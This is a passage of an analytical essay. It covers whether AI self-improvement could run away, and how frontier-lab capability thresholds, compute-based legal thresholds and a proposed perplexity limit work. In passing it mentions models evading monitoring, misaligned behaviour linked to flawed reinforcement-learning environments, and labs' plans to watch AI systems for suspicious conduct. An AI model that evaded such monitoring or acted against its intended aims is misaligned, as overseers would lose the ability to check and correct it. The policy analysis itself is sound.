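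An asymptote is possible only if the generations get shorter quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. Lengths of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on meet this condition because they add up to 1, but lengths of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on don't, because their sum has no limit. If generations shrink fast enough, the gain in each can be small, as long as the total gain has no upper limit. Larger gains per generation can't make up for generations that shrink too slowly.

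Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Redesigning the software around a model may take seconds, but improving pretraining takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology could take decades. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) likewise gives the software loop the shortest delays and chip production the longest. Ord suggests that growth would accelerate while AI shortens the loop, settle into a much faster exponential once the loop can't get any shorter, and finally level off.

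Ord borrows the term "generation time" partly from nuclear physics. He doesn't discuss delayed neutrons, but they help show when slow steps would restrain an AI loop. In the pile, the delay worked only because the prompt neutrons couldn't sustain the reaction alone. Similarly, chip factories and long training runs would hold back AI progress only if faster improvements, such as better software around an existing model, would eventually stop without them. Ord expects that they would, since those improvements affect only a small part of what makes AI good at research, while Yudkowsky's third scenario assumes that they would continue.

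Ord's result makes an asymptote less likely, but it doesn't make the loop safe. If AI made research ten times faster and changed nothing else, a decade of progress would take only a year. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded in July, Ord said that self-improvement probably wouldn't set off an explosion, but that he still considered one credible.

### Has the loop begun to sustain itself?

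Sudden jumps in technology are uncommon but do happen. In a survey completed in 2020, the research group AI Impacts examined nearly forty historical trends and found ten events that clearly put a trend more than a century ahead of its previous pace, along with 53 smaller or less certain jumps. The group looked for likely cases, so these counts don't give the odds of a jump in a technology picked at random. The ten include the first nuclear weapons, but also the steamship *Great Eastern* and the George Washington Bridge, which were simply far bigger than anything before them. The survey is therefore better evidence about jumps than about processes that sustain themselves.

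AI progress has sped up at least once. In December 2025 the research group Epoch AI reported that the best score on its index of AI capabilities had risen almost twice as fast since about April 2024 as it had before. The evaluation group METR measures how long a software task takes people when models have a 50% chance of completing it. In March 2025 it reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024.

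Whether such a curve is accelerating can depend on the scale. Ord points out that chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating, but Elo is logarithmic, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. He also warns that METR's measure could go to infinity without an intelligence explosion. A system that fails one task in 100 completes about 100 tasks per failure, and one that fails one in 1,000 completes about 1,000. A system that never fails would score infinity on this scale, but that would mean only that it is perfectly reliable on tasks of that kind.

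Even a real acceleration may not come from AI improving AI, since companies also spent more on chips and staff and adopted new training methods. A feedback loop can also speed up progress greatly while staying below its threshold. If each improvement led to half as much further improvement, k would be 0.5 and the loop would double the effect of everything people put in. At k = 0.9, it would multiply that effect by ten. Either would look like a sharp break in the trend, but progress would still fade if people stopped contributing. Fermi could check whether his pile was below the threshold by leaving the control rod in place and seeing whether the neutron count levelled off. Nobody has run the equivalent test on AI, because companies keep adding chips, money and researchers.

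The companies' own reports give a more direct view. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the company's trend, and Google DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment. Weeks later, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build its successors) a major factor in recent gains.

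Both statements could be true, despite the tension between them. At k = 0.3, the loop would supply 30% of all progress, enough to call it a major factor but far from self-sustaining. AI's help may also have offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, in which case the overall pace would hardly change.

A plot like Fermi's, with a quantity that falls to zero as the threshold approaches, would be useful, but Ord's analysis suggests that one will be hard to get. Whether growth has an asymptote depends on the whole future course of the loop, so measurements over a limited period can't show whether there is one without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. Even monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% wouldn't imply an asymptote. AI researchers have no theory that predicts the shape, as Fermi did. Ord suggests requiring companies to report their generation times, especially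 for pretraining and for the later training in which models practise on problems with checkable answers. Those figures wouldn't reveal k, but they would show whether the slow steps that now limit the loop are getting shorter.

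## Do the capability thresholds in safety policies mark real breakpoints?

A speed limit of 30 miles an hour is a threshold, but nothing in a car changes abruptly at 30. A crash at 31 involves about 7% more energy than a crash at 30, and the limit could have been 28 or 33. A steel rod buckles at its critical load whether or not anyone has set a limit. People can also base a declared limit on a real breakpoint. For the rod that buckles at 970 newtons, an engineer who wants a safety factor of 2 would set the limit at 485.

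A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a policy requires stronger safeguards. People set it, like a speed limit. It might still match a real breakpoint, as the engineer's limit does, and it might be useful even if it doesn't.

### How companies define their thresholds

According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers usually specify in advance which abilities would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction.

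OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework rated a capability "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if it could open unprecedented ones. It defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. High capability required safeguards before release, and Critical capability also required them during development. Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework used "critical capability levels", at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without countermeasures. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 8 July 2026.

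All three companies have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, but they put them in different places:

| Company | Pace of progress | Ability of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Two years' normal progress in one year | Could replace all the company's researchers and engineers at competitive cost |
| OpenAI (Critical) | A new generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Superhuman research scientist |
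| Google DeepMind | "Substantially" faster than in the past | Could replace any Google team that works on improving AI, at similar cost |

If these companies had found a breakpoint in the pace of research, they would presumably have set similar thresholds. Their thresholds differ, which suggests that each company chose a pace it would find alarming.

### One threshold from definition to safeguard

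Anthropic's threshold for automated research is the best documented, partly because the company had to describe it to investors. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the policy and the filings at length. The threshold requires a doubling of progress, not just of researchers' productivity. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or chips, accounts for a substantial part of the speed-up, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

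In the simple chain-reaction model, a doubling corresponds to k = 0.5, well below the point where progress would sustain itself. So the twofold threshold isn't a breakpoint in that model, but crossing it could be an early sign of one. The condition about further acceleration comes closer to testing for a breakpoint, but applying it requires a forecast.

Anthropic has measured the pace of AI progress with a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. When progress speeds up, the trend in these scores gets steeper, but only after the research that caused the speedup is done.

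In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. Outside evaluators at METR, who had access to the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. The difference between 1.97 and 2 decides whether the policy applies, but it would hardly matter to the risk.

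On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened. On 9 November it wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. The next day it declared that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

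Under the policy, Anthropic then plans to record critical development activity and have AI search the records for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also plans security research, systematic tests of whether its models have the intended aims, and better methods for finding ways around its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company reached one goal of the last kind on 6 October with an automated system for attacking the company's biological-weapons filters. These measures are mostly duties to watch, test and report. The policy's recommendations for the whole industry are more demanding, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

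Anthropic slowed down somewhat three weeks later. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that the company delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks and promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. Adding two weeks to a three-month development cycle would slow the loop by about 13% but wouldn't reduce how much each model improves the next.

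### Computing power as a stand-in

Legislators have mostly based their thresholds on training compute, which is easier to measure than capability. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its developer must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California's SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that explains their own capability thresholds.

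Regulators use computing power mainly because a developer can estimate it before training begins. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ in 90 days, which is above the European threshold and below the Californian one. A regulator can check the estimate from the number of chips and the length of the run. Models trained with more computing power also tend to be more capable, so the rules exempt small developers whose models are unlikely to be dangerous.

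No known ability appears at either threshold, and the link between computing power and ability is weakening. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* calls computing power an increasingly unreliable proxy, partly because some uses of it improve a model more than others, though it still has advantages over many alternatives. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of that year's Claude models with less than 10²⁶ operations (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). If that figure covers all stages of training, those models fall outside California's definition of a frontier model, even though some of them advanced the frontier. To account for such changes, the EU lets the European Commission adjust its threshold and designate models below it.

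### Why a declared line needs a margin

Developers test models at intervals, and a model can cross a line between two tests. Suppose a score doubles every four months, the developer tests every two months, and the limit is 100. The score can grow by a factor of 2^(2/4), or 1.41, between tests. A model that scores 75 today would reach 106 by the next test, having crossed the limit about ten days earlier. The alarm must therefore go off at 100/1.41, or 71, about 30% below the limit. In general,

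alarm level = limit × 2^(−t/d)

where d is the doubling time and t is the time between tests. Google DeepMind uses the same principle when it gives its early-warning tests an "alert threshold", meant to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next round.

That margin leaves no time to respond. If the safeguards take three months to build, t is five months and the alarm has to go off at 42. If the score then starts doubling every two months, the alarm has to go off at 18. A cautious developer would set it lower still to allow for errors in the test, but a lower alarm interrupts work on harmless models more often.

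The formula also assumes that the developer knows how fast the score will grow. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an essay on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, argues that the company appeared to make about half a year's normal progress in two months. At that rate, a model scoring just below the alarm level of 71 in the example above would reach 200, twice the limit, by the next test.

"30% below" also means little on a scale without natural units. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* points out that the step from an IQ of 85 to 100 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as the one from 115 to 130, and the Epoch index has the same problem. On such a scale, it makes more sense to express the margin in months of expected progress.

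An abrupt jump could cross any margin between an alarm and a limit. If a developer had set a limit of 50% on three-digit addition and an alarm at 35%, GPT-3's rise from 8% to 80% between two neighbouring model sizes would have passed both at once. Testing models of intermediate size helps if scores rise gradually between the two sizes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that relevant abilities "might change suddenly with scale" among the limitations of its assessment of misaligned AI.

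### The proposal to limit perplexity

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman want all labs to follow the same rules so that cautious ones don't fall behind (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

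Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which they call the "closest approximation of model IQ". It is another way of writing the pretraining loss:

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had made the case for this measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which argues that most AI methods harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict text. He also published OpenAI's losses on a fixed sample of the company's code, which were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

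That range is a forecast, and the significance of 0.76 became clear only afterwards. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which value.

The pace matters too. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. They call the point where the lines meet a "breakpoint", which in statistics means a change of slope, in this case over time. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old pace and less than five months at the new one. Toby Ord suspects that the bend is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this explanation but notes that OpenAI's sample is small.

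### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve and three objections to using loss as a limit. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer. His main objection is that loss misses what models learn after pretraining, especially through reinforcement learning, in which they practise tasks and get rewards for success. He compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which Faisal reports:

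| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss indicates the minimum it can probably do, but not the maximum.

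He also considers the measure easy to game. According to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), he argues that a developer could change its training methods so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as able, at almost no cost. Even an honest comparison between companies is difficult. Suppose a model's errors on a line of code add up to 9. The loss, which is the average per token, is 0.9 if the company cuts the line into ten tokens and 1.0 if it cuts the line into nine. Measuring error per character would fix that problem, but the companies would still have to agree on a text that none of them had trained on.

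Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for this training and has evidence that flawed environments contributed to recent incidents.

These objections are strong against a limit on loss alone, but by Kaplan's own summary, Pachocki had proposed a limit based on loss "and other measurements". Kaplan would also keep tracking loss, along with the finished model's ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. He would have outside auditors inside the companies check the numbers. Altman and Brockman say that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Monitoring might fail abruptly at some level of ability, and a limit just below that level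 would then track a real breakpoint. But Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

### Whether declared lines are worth having

Naming a threshold in advance makes it harder for a company to decide later, when it has a valuable model ready to use, that the risk is acceptable after all. It also lets outsiders check whether the company has kept its word. METR could dispute Anthropic's assessment in August because the policy had given it a number to calculate, a factor of 2, and not just a promise to be careful. A threshold can serve these purposes without marking a breakpoint, just as a speed limit of 30 can prevent crashes even though 30 isn't a special number.

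An arbitrary line is easier to move, however, because no fact shows that the new position is wrong. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research before its August report. In a discussion of an earlier version, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a critic objected that the company could "retroactively declare red lines green", and that personal judgment had replaced tests specified in advance. An early Anthropic threshold did use a precise test, which required a model to pass at least half of a set of tasks, succeeding at each in at least one of ten attempts. But *Responsible Scaling*, from the policy institute IAPS, objects that such a score is hard to translate into risk to society. It prefers thresholds such as a 0.01 percentage-point increase in the chance of a biological catastrophe. That would be less arbitrary, but nobody can measure so small a change in probability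 by testing a model.

Tests may also miss the crossing of a threshold. Anthropic has admitted that it recognised an acceleration only after it had happened. Acting on forecasts, as Anthropic did in November, avoids that delay but makes the decision harder to check. METR says that Anthropic's redactions kept it from publishing forecasts for future models, and Zinner notes that Anthropic hasn't said which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.
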